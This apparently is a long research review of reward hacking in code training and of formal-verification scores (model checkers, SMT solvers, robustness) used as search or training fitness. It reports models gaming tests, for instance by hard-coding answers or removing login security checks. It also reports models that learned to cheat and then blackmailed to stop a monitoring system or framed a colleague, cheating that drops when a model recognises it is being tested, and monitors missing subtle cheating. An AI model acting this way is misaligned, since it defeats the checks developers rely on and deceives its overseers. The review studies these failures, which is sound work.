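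Different behaviour is not always wrong, since a bug report may leave details open. The difference showed on an input that the bug report described in 8.2% of tasks for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger. Rajan also found some evidence in the tests' favour. When the stronger attacker could not see any of the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" turned out to be the reference fix, perhaps because the easiest way to pass the tests for a small bug is to repair it.

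Attack rates measure what deliberate cheating could get past the tests. To find out what ordinary agents had got past them, Rajan examined attempts that other researchers had used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Those researchers included only attempts that passed the tests, so the tests had acted as the reward. Of the 873 patches that Rajan could compare by running them, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on an input described in the task. A language model judged about a third of these (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes and the rest harmless or unclear. The 6.9% figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how two models' reviews are combined. No person checked the labels. One wrong fix detected the random numbers used by the tests and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a login service.

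In similar audits, 5.4% of the fixes in a second training set, R2E-Gym, were wrong, as were 2.3% in a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. So perhaps one rewarded program in twenty is wrong, even though a strong attacker can defeat the tests for more than half the tasks. This low error rate is reassuring about data already collected but less so about further training, because a policy can learn to trigger an error that was rare at the start, as it did in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues with planted errors.

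The program that computes the reward can have faults. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looked for them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict checker for simple Python functions and gave both 100 wrong programs in each of ten runs. The faulty checker ran only the visible tests and accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. It accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs on average, and the strict one accepted none. In a version of the experiment that fixed the checker in steps, ignoring printed text cut the number of wrong programs accepted from 55 to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

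Ray planted these faults, so the percentages don't measure how common such faults are in real training. The experiments are better evidence of how quickly a search finds a fault. On simple arithmetic questions, a search that kept and mutated high-scoring answers reached an average reward of 0.97 against a faulty checker, but only 15% of its answers were correct according to a strict checker. When the search used the strict checker, reward and correctness agreed. Ray trained no language model, but the results still show that repeated scoring can concentrate a search on a checker's mistakes.

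### Paying for the share of tests passed

Most of this evidence concerns tests scored as pass/fail. Some training teams have graded them. CodeRL, a method by Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), gave a program +1 for passing all its tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. A program that failed one test therefore scored the same as one that failed them all. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed this flat region in *RLTF* by adding a reward that rises with the share of tests passed:

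$$r = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed}}$$

A program that passes 12 of 15 tests gets 0.74 under this formula. The motive was density, the same as for graded formal scores.

The developers of DeepCoder, an open coding model with 14 billion parameters, chose not to give partial credit for passing only some tests. Their 2025 report explains that rewarding a model with *K*/*N* for passing *K* of *N* tests can lead it to print the answers to the public tests or pass only simple edge cases. DeepCoder's reward was 1 for passing every sampled test and 0 otherwise. For problems with very many tests, the developers kept the 15 hardest, judged by input length.

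GRPO can reinforce gaming when the reward is the fraction of tests passed. Suppose that 3 of a problem's 15 tests appear in the task description with their answers, and that one of eight attempts just prints those three answers while the other seven pass no tests. With a pass/fail reward, all eight attempts score 0 and provide no training signal. With the fractional reward, the program that prints the answers scores 0.2. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that program gets the same advantage as a fully correct program would if the other seven scored 0.

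Gabor and colleagues' counts suggest how often such a case might arise. On the sound problems, 33 of Claude Code's solutions either stored answers or used a heuristic, and 26 of these failed at least one visible test. A pass/fail reward would have given credit only to the other 7, while a reward for the fraction of tests passed could have given some credit to nearly all 33. Some of that credit would be deserved, because a program that solves small inputs correctly may be a step towards one that solves them all. But the fraction passed does not distinguish such a program from one that has memorised a few answers and is no closer to a full solution.

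Graded scores also let tasks that the model never solves influence its training. The Qwen Team found that such tasks were much more likely than others to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. Partial credit on a task with mismatched tests would teach the model to meet requirements that are not in the instructions.

In SpecBench, two of the three search methods use a graded score, the share of visible tests passed, to choose which version of a program to develop further or keep. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. With the agent Codex, a method that always keeps the best-scoring version produced the largest gap, but with OpenCode the same method did better than a tree search. SpecBench included no search guided by a pass/fail score, so its results cannot show that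 grading caused the gaps. DeepCoder's developers object to partial credit, but they did not report a second model trained on the fraction of tests passed. Their objection is plausible and fits the theory, but it rests more on judgement than on a controlled comparison. It would also apply to a formal score in which some properties are much easier to satisfy than others.

### Whether learned cheating spreads

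When a model learns to cheat on its training tests, the damage can extend beyond bad programs. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to game coding environments during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in an open model with 70 billion parameters. They replaced the expected answers in the tests for 103 coding problems with wrong ones, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at the available loopholes. In most training runs, the model learned to exploit them, and by the end it did so in nearly every attempt. The researchers then placed the models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a human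 colleague for misconduct. Such misbehavior became more common as models learned to exploit the loopholes, but not in runs where the model never discovered them.

How much learning to game tests worsens a model's behaviour elsewhere depends on how the training presents the gaming. When the instructions said that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the models still gamed the tests but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to game them. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found it effective, but Golechha and colleagues (2026), in another replication, saw no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then endorsed that view when asked, but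 its later misconduct got worse.

The hints and the impossible tests make this an extreme case, and ordinary training would reward gaming far less consistently. But a model might learn the same lesson by knowingly exploiting a gap in a formal specification, and these experiments cannot rule that out. A developer would want a formal score to give the model fewer opportunities to learn that lesson.

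### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates vary widely between models and tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably disclose it. In software tests by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any model publicly tested up to then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

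OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models do far better than their rivals' in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which runs agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

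| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is large, although Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Recency alone does not explain the ranking, since Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen dates from November 2026. The scenarios also extend beyond coding tests. In one, an agent meant to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

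Low cheating rates in a test may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the independent researcher peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment with an obvious opportunity to do so. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same line had lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The comparison took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 still cheated least, at about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5.

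These figures describe finished models, after any corrections by their developers. They are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce cheating without formally verifying every program. But they give little reason to think the tests used in training have become harder to game, because a model may have learned not to exploit loopholes that remain.

### Better tests and monitoring

A developer might reasonably conclude that tests need repair more than replacement. The best evidence for this view comes from the Qwen Team, which removed tasks whose tests did not match their instructions and monitored how agents reached their solutions as well as whether the solutions passed. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The 0.56% includes only hacking that the team's methods could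 recognise, but the rise in clean solutions is hard to dismiss.

Newer benchmarks include such protection from the start. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the grader rebuilds the program from its source code and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or change the score. A step scores zero if any of the tests fail to run. The benchmark's developers also attacked their own graders before release. Such measures work well in some fields. In Rajan's audit, an automated attacker defeated none of 61 graders for scientific tasks. Leaky tests may also do little harm in training. Rajan cites a preregistered comparison on simple Python problems in which leaky tests changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points.

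Tests are hard to repair. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of them rejected the reference fix. A second model, which judged whether the remaining tests blocked the exploits, was wrong in 38% of the cases that could be settled by running the code. It reported seven hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. Checking every new test by running it worked much better, producing working tests against 290 of 324 wrong fixes. But that check needs a correct reference program, which developers have for old bugs but usually lack for new work. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, yet Rajan's attacker still defeated 23 of the 100 tasks it tried from the repaired version.

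Monitors also make mistakes. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, assembled 517 artificial records of coding sessions, about half of which contained some form of cheating, and asked language models to find it. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The judges in EvilGenie were almost perfect, but they were looking for blatant tricks in short programs, whereas Deshpande and colleagues designed their cases to be subtle. Later models may well do better than GPT-5.2, but the cheating they have to detect will also come from later models.

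A formal score would close only some of these gaps. An agent that copied a finished solution would still get full marks, because a verifier checks only the program, not how the agent obtained it. Formal scores therefore need monitoring too, and the fair comparison is with well-maintained tests under the same monitoring. Their advantage over such tests is in rejecting wrong programs that pass tests that look sound. Rajan found such programs at a rate of a few per cent in existing training data, and a stronger policy could learn to produce a larger share.

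## Evolutionary search scored by a model checker

*Automated program repair using genetic programming and model checking* (Zojaji, Ladani and Khalilian, 2016) uses a model checker instead of tests to compute the fitness of candidate repairs for Java programs, with the aim of avoiding unreliable patches like GenProg's. Johnson had tried the idea nine years earlier on a much smaller problem. Johnson argued that researchers who already have a clear specification lose information when they reduce it to a handful of test cases.

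### The coffee machine

Johnson's search builds a controller for a coffee machine, an automaton whose states carry labels such as "coffee" and "reset" and whose links can read or change variables. A second, fixed automaton represents the customer. The search starts from a controller with a single state. Every mutated copy gains a new link, 40% of copies also gain a new state, and 30% lose a link. Johnson chose this slow growth because a large random automaton has so many routes that a property such as "X must always be followed by Y" will probably fail on one of them.

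In the easier task, the customer inserts a coin, the machine serves coffee, and it then resets. Johnson's specification has eight properties, and the fitness is the number satisfied:

1. The system can reach a state in which a coin has been inserted.
2. It can reach the coffee state.
3. It can reach the reset state.
4. Once the customer has started, coffee must follow.
5. After serving coffee, the machine can reset.
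6. After serving coffee, the machine must reset.
7. After serving one coffee, the machine never serves another.
8. Without a coin there is no coffee.

Some of these properties are only steps towards others. Any machine that satisfies property 6 also satisfies 2, 3 and 5, so those three add nothing to the final requirement. Johnson included such properties so that partly built machines could earn some of the score.

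Property 7 shows how Johnson dealt with vacuous satisfaction. Its formula is

$$\text{EF coffee} \;\wedge\; \text{AG}(\text{coffee} \rightarrow \text{AX AG}\,\neg\text{coffee})$$

where AX means "in the next state, on every path". The second half is true of a machine that never serves coffee at all. The first half, "coffee can be reached", makes such a machine fail. Properties 5, 6 and 8 contain the same clause. Without these clauses, the single-state machine that starts the search would satisfy four of the eight properties by doing nothing, and a first clumsy attempt at serving coffee could lose those points. With the clauses, it fails all four.

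Property 8 is stricter than its English description, which shows that a formula can differ from its intended meaning even in an eight-line specification for a toy problem. The formula rules out coffee on every path from any state in which the coin variable is 0, including paths on which the customer then pays. It also requires coffee to be reachable, so no machine that starts with the variable at 0 can satisfy it, and the successful machines must have started with the variable at 1.

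The search satisfied all eight properties in 25 of 30 runs, after 6.5 rounds on average, and satisfied seven properties in the other five runs. The harder task adds tea, which costs two coins, and has seventeen properties. None of the 30 runs on this task satisfied every property, but they satisfied 14 on average, and seven runs satisfied 16.

A machine that satisfies 16 of the 17 properties may still be far from success, because the one it fails could be the one that prevents free drinks. Two of the properties forbid tea after the customer chooses one coin and coffee after the customer chooses two. Neither has a "can be reached" clause, so a machine that serves nothing gets credit for both. The count can also stay the same while the machine improves, because a new state starts out unconnected and changes no property until a link makes it reachable.

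Johnson suggested smoothing the score, for example by giving more weight to properties that few candidates satisfy, using counterexamples to estimate how far a machine is from a solution, or estimating what share of paths satisfy a property. But the score may not have been the main obstacle, since the search stopped after 30 rounds of 20 copies and each run on the harder task therefore checked at most 600 machines.

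### Degrees of satisfaction

Katz and Peled (2008), in *Model Checking-Based Genetic Programming with an Application to Mutual Exclusion*, argued that a yes or no for each property gives too few distinct scores to guide evolution through gradual improvements. In *Synthesizing, correcting and improving code, using model checking-based genetic programming* (Katz and Peled, 2016), they explain that a model checker provides a guarantee that testing cannot, but counting the few properties it checks gives far fewer possible scores than a large test suite. With seven properties, the count has only eight possible values, and they expect such a score to have very little chance of leading the search to a solution.

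They grade each property by how many of the program's executions satisfy it. They write the properties in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a single execution, and a program satisfies the formula if all its executions do. Their 2016 scale has five levels, which the examples below apply to the property that a process waiting for a shared resource eventually gets it. In these examples, a scheduler chooses at random which process runs next.

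| Level | Executions that satisfy the property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The process can never get the resource |
| 2 | Some, but with probability 0 | Every request risks blocking the process for good, so sooner or later one does |
| 3 | A share with probability between 0 and 1 | One early choice decides whether the process is blocked for good |
| 4 | Not all, but with probability 1 | The process misses out only if the scheduler is against it at every turn, for ever |
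| 5 | All | The process always gets the resource |

An ordinary model checker would report the same failure for levels 1 to 4. The exact probabilities of the scheduler's choices do not affect the level, as long as each probability is above zero.

Katz and Peled's published success rates come from the coarser, four-level scale of 2008. The scale measures how much a hostile scheduler would have to do to violate a property. A property scores 0 if every execution violates it, 70 if a finite number of bad choices can make violation unavoidable, 80 if violation takes an endless series of bad choices, and 100 if violation is impossible. A program with two properties at 70 outscores one that fully satisfies one property and completely fails the other, which encourages the search to improve several properties in parallel.

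### A program that lets one process starve

Katz and Peled's main example is mutual exclusion, a classic problem in concurrent programming. Two processes repeatedly need a shared resource. The code that uses it is called the critical section, and the two processes must never be in it at the same time. The search generates the code that runs just before and just after the critical section, and both processes run the same code.

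The stricter version has seven properties. One is mutual exclusion. The other six are three properties applied to each of the two processes: a process that has left the critical section eventually finishes its exit code, a process that wants to enter gets in if the other does not want to, and a process that wants to enter eventually does. Violating the last of these is called starvation.

One run produced the following program before it found a solution, shown here with clearer variable names. Each process has a number, 0 or 1, where *me* is its own number and *other* is the other process's number.

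```
want[me] = 1
while want[other] == 1:
    while want[0] != other:
        want[me] = 0
    want[me] = 1
(critical section)
want[me] = 0
```

When both processes want to enter, process 0 keeps its flag at 1 and waits. For process 1, *other* is 0, so the inner loop keeps process 1's flag at 0 while process 0's flag is 1, and process 1 always gives way. If process 0 keeps trying to enter again, and process 1 happens to check process 0's flag only when it is 1, process 1 never enters.

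This violation occurs only if bad luck continues forever, so the property scores 80. On the five-level scale it would be at level 4. The other six properties score 100, and the average is 97.14. Katz and Peled also subtract 0.1 for every node of the program because evolved programs tend to fill up with useless code. A node is an instruction, operator, variable or constant in the program's tree representation. This program has 28 nodes, so it loses 2.8 points and ends with the published score of 94.34.

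Two more mutations made the program correct. The first added a line after the critical section that records which process used it last. Nothing read that record yet, so the line only made the program longer and lowered its score by about half a point. The second changed the inner loop so that the process that last used the critical section gives way. The resulting program resembles Dekker's algorithm, a well-known solution, and scores 96.70. The added line survived long enough to be used because selection was partly random, and a higher score only raised a program's chance of being kept. Johnson's rule of always keeping the best copy would probably have discarded it.

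Because of the length penalty, a correct program can score below a shorter incorrect one. Raising the score on one of seven properties from 80 to 100 adds 2.86 points, so a repair that needed 29 more nodes would have scored below the program that starves process 1. The search therefore ends when all properties hold, whatever the score.

### Stopping idle programs from scoring

Two processes that wait forever to enter the critical section are never in it at the same time. They also satisfy the properties about exit code, since neither reaches it. A simple count of satisfied properties would give this useless program three points out of seven.

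Adding Johnson's "can be reached" clause does not work in LTL. CTL can require that *some* path reaches a state, but an LTL formula has to hold on every execution. If a property also required that "the process tries to enter", it would reject every program in which a process may never try, even though the task permits such programs. Katz and Peled instead grade a conditional property only on executions in which its condition arises. If no such execution exists, the property usually scores 0.

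They also rank the properties by importance. If mutual exclusion does not fully hold, the tool skips the remaining properties and scores them 0, and it applies the same rule at each later rank. The program that waits forever gets 100 for mutual exclusion and 0 for everything else, an average of about 14.

The scoring still had one loophole. A program that stops dead scores slightly less than one stuck in an endless loop, so adding lines that turn the first fault into the second raises the score without fixing anything. Katz and Peled knew this and accepted it, because extra lines near the fault make a later mutation more likely to remove the fault. They report that this happened in one of their successful runs.

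### Success rates

Each run created up to about 300,000 programs. Katz and Peled do not give the number of runs.

| Task | Known solution | Successful runs | Programs tested per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadlock, two shared bits | One-bit protocol | 40% | 156,600 |
| No starvation, three bits, simple conditions | Dekker's algorithm | 6% | 282,300 |
| No starvation, three bits, conditions with "and" and "or" | Peterson's algorithm | 7% | 271,950 |

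An average run took between two and seven minutes on a single processor of the time. With a 6% success rate, a user who restarted failed runs could expect a correct program after roughly two hours. That rate would be poor for a trained policy, but a search needs to succeed only once, and the model checker detects when it does.

With more building blocks and constraints, the tool also found two algorithms that Katz and Peled call arguably simpler than Peterson's. These results are real achievements because such programs, though short, are hard to get right. They are weaker evidence for the graded levels, because neither paper reports a run scored by a simple count of properties. Katz and Peled's searches also tested hundreds of times as many programs per run as Johnson's, which could account for much of the difference in results.

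The choice of levels seems to matter. Katz and Peled wrote in 2008 that probabilistic and quantitative model checking, two other sources of finer scores, had not led their searches to solutions, though they gave no figures. The five-level scale, which uses probabilities, has no published success rates. Katz and Peled also sometimes give certain properties more weight, and they expect the user to tune the weights when a search gets stuck. The success rates do not include that human effort. The search method may matter too. In *Program Generation using Simulated Annealing and Model Checking*, Husien and Schewe argue that simulated annealing, another general search technique, suits the problem better than genetic programming.

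### When the number of processes varies

With two processes, the program has finitely many states, and the model checker can examine them all. A program for any number of processes represents an infinite family of systems, one for each number, and no algorithm can decide in general whether every system in such a family satisfies a property. Most interesting programs represent infinite families too, including any sorting routine that must handle lists of every length.

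Katz and Peled could check each candidate program on only some instances of a task. One task was to elect a leader among processes arranged in a ring, each with a different number, so that the process with the highest number wins. The numbers can be assigned in 40,320 ways in a ring of eight, and each way is a separate system with its own large set of states. Checking them all for every candidate would take far too long, so the tool keeps the instances on which earlier candidates failed and checks each new candidate against those. It rediscovered a known algorithm whose number of messages grows with the square of the ring's size, but none of the faster ones.

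Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, call this use of a model checker generalised testing. Each check covers every execution of one instance, far more than an ordinary test does. But the checks still cover only a sample of instances, so a program could pass on all the stored instances and fail on others, just as GenProg's patches overfitted their test suites.

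The method still found and repaired a real error in α-core, a published protocol that coordinates processes' participation in joint actions, with a supervisor for each action. The protocol has to work for any number of processes and any pattern of connections. Katz and Peled's 2010 paper, *Code Mutation in Verification and Automatic Code Correction*, describes two alternating searches. One evolves patterns of connections and gives higher fitness to patterns that come closer to making the protocol fail. The other evolves the protocol and checks it against every failing pattern found so far.

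The smallest pattern that exposed the error had two processes and two supervisors. In the original code, a supervisor reduced a counter whenever it was above zero. The repaired line reduces it only if the message's sender belongs to a particular set. The alternation ends when the tool can no longer find a pattern that breaks the protocol. This is good evidence that the repair works, but not proof, as Katz and Peled acknowledge.

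### Adding properties to a test score

Tsarev and Egorov (2011), in *Finite State Machine Induction using Genetic Algorithm*, kept the tests and added a model checker. Their task was to evolve a controller for lift doors from nine tests and five temporal properties. Each test gives a sequence of events, such as a button press or an obstacle in the doorway, and the sequence of actions that should follow. The fitness is, in simplified form,

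$$100 \times (\text{average closeness to the expected actions}) + 10 \times \frac{\text{properties satisfied}}{5}$$

plus up to one point for having few transitions. Closeness depends on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the controller's actions into the expected ones, so a nearly right answer gets partial credit. Each test is worth about 11 points and each property 2. The tests therefore do most of the steering, and the properties separate controllers that do about equally well on them.

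Tsarev and Egorov ran the search 1,000 times with this mixed score and 1,000 times with tests alone. The search found a correct controller in all 1,000 runs with the mixed score and in 9 runs with tests alone. One controller that passed every test could order the doors to open when they were already open, or to close when they were jammed.

The difference is large, but the comparison favours the mixed score in several ways. There were only nine tests, and the mixed search had five properties to work from as well. It also used counterexamples from the model checker to choose which transitions to change, and it evaluated about 725,000 controllers per run, against 75,000 for the search using tests alone. Tsarev and Egorov describe no separate check of correctness. If "correct" means that a controller satisfies the five properties, the mixed search succeeded partly by definition, because its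 score rewarded satisfying them.

A fairer baseline would use tests to guide the search and the model checker only to accept or reject the winning controller. At 9 successes per 1,000 runs, repeating the test-only search until a controller was correct would take about 8.3 million evaluations on average. The mixed search needed less than a tenth of that, although each of its evaluations takes more computation because it includes model checking. So on this one task, using the properties to guide the search as well as to check the result probably helped.

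### Turning failed proofs into tests

*Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (Krawiec, Błądek and colleagues, 2018) also combines tests with formal verification, but a program's fitness is only the number of tests it passes. The search starts with a formal specification and an empty set of tests. When a program passes all the current tests, an SMT solver tries to prove that it meets the specification for every input. The search ends if the proof succeeds; otherwise, the solver returns an input on which the program is wrong, and that input becomes a new test.

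Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers *x* and *y*. A program that always returns *x* fails the proof, perhaps with the counterexample *x* = 1, *y* = 5. A program that always returns *y* passes that test, but the solver refutes it with *x* = 4, *y* = 0. Neither program passes both tests. A program that stored the two answers, like the lookup table in the list task, would pass them, but the solver would refute any such table with a new input.

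*Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) used a similar loop, with a program's fitness being the number of collected inputs on which it met its specification. Katz and Peled's 2014 paper combined such tests with graded proof results. For each postcondition, an SMT solver determined whether the program met it on no inputs, some inputs or all inputs. Tests on inputs that earlier candidates had failed added finer grades between these levels.

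One task was to average two whole numbers, rounding down, without overflow. The first candidate added the numbers and halved the sum. With 8-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 255, the sum of 200 and 100 wraps round to 44, so the program returns 22. The solver refuted this candidate with a pair of large inputs. The second candidate halved each number before adding, which gives 3 instead of 4 for the inputs 3 and 5. The solver refuted it with a pair of odd inputs. These two counterexamples were enough to steer the search to a third candidate, which used bitwise operations and was correct for every input.

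Krawiec and colleagues measured how much the choice of tests matters by comparing their method, which adds the counterexample from each failed proof as a new test, with a baseline that adds a random test instead. They ran both on small integer problems, such as finding a median or checking whether numbers are in order. When both methods were limited to 100,000 program evaluations, counterexamples usually did only slightly better, and random tests did better on a few problems. Given equal computing time, counterexamples did clearly better.

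Both methods accepted a program only after a proof, so the experiment compares two sources of tests under the same formal guarantee. It gives little evidence of how a search without any verifier would have done. It does show that a formal specification can improve a test-based score by supplying better tests.

### Measuring the distance from violation

Katz and Peled's levels rank the ways a property can fail, but do not measure how badly it fails. Signal temporal logic (STL) makes it possible to measure this for systems described by numbers, such as speeds and positions. Its formulas place conditions on quantities that change over time, and each formula has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the formula holds with some margin and negative if it is violated.

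The calculation starts from simple inequalities. If a car's speed must stay below 20.5, a speed of 20.3 has a robustness of 0.2 and a speed of 20.7 has −0.2. Larger formulas follow a few rules:

- "*p* and *q*" takes the smaller of the two values, and "*p* or *q*" the larger.
- "Not *p*" reverses the sign.
- "Always *p*" takes the lowest value of *p* over the time interval.
- "Eventually *p*" takes the highest.

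If a car must always keep its speed below 20.5 and its heading below 0.3 radians, its robustness is the smallest margin it has on either limit at any moment. If its speed peaks at 20.3 and its heading at 0.25, the smallest margins are 0.2 for speed and 0.05 for heading, so the robustness is 0.05.

Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues (2021), in *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*, used this measure as the fitness in an evolutionary search for controllers. Because the measure takes the minimum over all requirements, a controller that breaks one has negative robustness however well it meets the others. With counting, Johnson's seventeen-property machine could make up for giving away free drinks by satisfying its other sixteen properties. The drawback of the minimum is that improving any requirement except the worst leaves the score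 unchanged. The minimum also compares quantities in different units, so a small margin in radians can hide a change in speed.

The search scores each candidate against a formal specification by computing its robustness on a few simulated runs, seven in the car example, so the score covers only sampled inputs. A reachability analysis then checks the best controller by computing a region that contains every state the system could be in at each moment. If that region violates the specification, the analysis finds a starting state that leads to a violation, and the search adds it to the simulations. The first car controller failed this check because some possible final states lay outside the target region.

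All ten runs on the car example produced a verified controller, after 3 to 19 rounds of correction and a median of 42 minutes. An existing method solves the same problem in about 10 seconds, but its controller takes more memory. In a task that required a line of vehicles to accelerate together, the search succeeded in all ten runs with two vehicles, nine of ten with three and none with four.

### How much the comparisons with tests establish

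Of the studies with success rates, only those by Tsarev and Egorov and by Krawiec and colleagues included a search guided by ordinary tests. The studies by Johnson, by Katz and Peled, and by Verdier and colleagues did not, and their case for formal scores rests on the argument that formal checks cover what tests miss. That argument needs no experiment, but one is needed to show whether a search guided by formal scores finds programs as readily as one guided by test scores, and whether those programs do the intended task more often.

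The only direct measurement on the second point comes from the lift-door task, which was small and had a thin test suite. The winning score there weighted tests ten times as heavily as properties. Tsarev and Egorov rejected a score based on properties alone without trying it, because it would have too few values. No study here measured what happens when a purely formal score replaces tests.

The results fit a more modest view that tests or simulations can provide most of the guidance, as long as a verifier decides when the search is finished and its counterexamples improve the tests. Katz and Peled show that purely formal guidance can also work, at least for very short programs, when the properties are graded finely enough.

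## Language models ranked by how many temporal properties they satisfy

Johnson's fitness score, the number of temporal properties a candidate satisfies, can also be used to train a language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) used such a count to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to write driving instructions. Far stronger models have long since replaced Llama 2, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but it remains the closest counterpart to Johnson's search. The paper includes all its formulas, so a reader can work out what the score rewards.

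### From driving instructions to ranked pairs

The model answers a prompt such as "turn right at the traffic light" with a numbered list of steps in English. A model checker cannot examine English, so the list goes through several conversions:

1. A further prompt asks the model to rephrase its list in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
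2. A parser turns the list into an automaton with one state per step. An "if" in the text becomes an arrow that the car follows only when the condition holds.
3. The procedure combines this controller with a second automaton, supplied in advance, that describes how lights, cars and pedestrians can change at a junction.
4. The model checker NuSMV tests the combination against 15 traffic rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), from every possible starting state.

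Of two answers to the same prompt, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred answer. Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 such pairs and trained the model on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

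where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the original model.

During 200 passes through the data, the share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%, or from about 9 rules to between 13 and 14. It also rose on driving tasks absent from the training data, though the rules were the same.

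In one example, the language model's instructions for a right turn before training were to go forward on green, look for a car from the left, check for pedestrians, and turn if there were none. The model checker NuSMV found a run in which the light turns red and a car arrives from the left during the pedestrian check. The controller does not look left again, so it turns into the car's path and breaks rule 5. After training, the instructions put both checks together immediately before the turn and satisfied all 15 rules. Yang and colleagues argue that a person would hardly have noticed the fault, and a handful of test drives could easily have missed it too.

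The left-turn example is less reassuring. The original instructions, which failed rule 12, told the driver to wait for the left-turn light and then for oncoming traffic to clear. The trained model's version tells the driver to turn left if the light is green and to stop if it is not. It satisfies all 15 rules but drops the sensible precaution of waiting for oncoming traffic to clear. The rules require a check for oncoming cars only when the left-turn light is not green.

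Part of the overall gain may also come from wording. NuSMV checks the automaton, not the English text, so a mistake in the rephrasing step can produce an automaton that violates rules the original answer satisfied. Yang and colleagues reasonably wanted training to produce answers that convert more reliably, but the rise from 60% to 90% combines better conversion with better driving.

### A car that only stops

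The analysis below tests the score on a controller that always chooses "stop". Yang and colleagues report no such controller, and both of their trained examples make the requested turn.

The main text of their paper prints five rules. Two require the car to stop eventually, after it meets a pedestrian or a stop sign. The other three forbid going straight or turning under certain conditions. A car that only stops satisfies all five. The full list, in the appendix to *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, divides as follows:

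| What the rule demands | Rules | Car that only stops |
|---|---|---|
| No movement of a certain kind under certain conditions | 2, 3, 5, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15 | satisfies all 8 |
| An eventual stop | 1, 4, 8 | satisfies all 3 |
| Some action at every moment | 6 | satisfies it |
| Eventually something other than stopping | 7, 10, 13 | breaks all 3 |

The rules do require some progress, after a green light or at a clear stop sign, but the stationary car still satisfies 12 of the 15, or 80%. The untrained model's average is 60%, so in a ranked pair the stationary car would usually have ranked above a typical early answer, though below a controller that satisfied all 15.

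The score of 80% assumes that traffic lights and stop signs can both appear. At a junction with an ordinary traffic light and no stop sign, rule 13 never applies and the stationary car satisfies 13 rules. With a stop sign and no light it satisfies 14, and at a roundabout with neither it satisfies all 15. A car that drives straight on at such a roundabout does worse, because rule 3 forbids going straight whenever "green traffic light" is false, as it always is without a light. Yang and colleagues built a separate traffic model for each type of junction and also joined them into one. A reported average above 90% is too high for a policy that only stops if it comes from the joined model, but if it comes from the separate models, the policy could still stop unnecessarily a good deal of the time.

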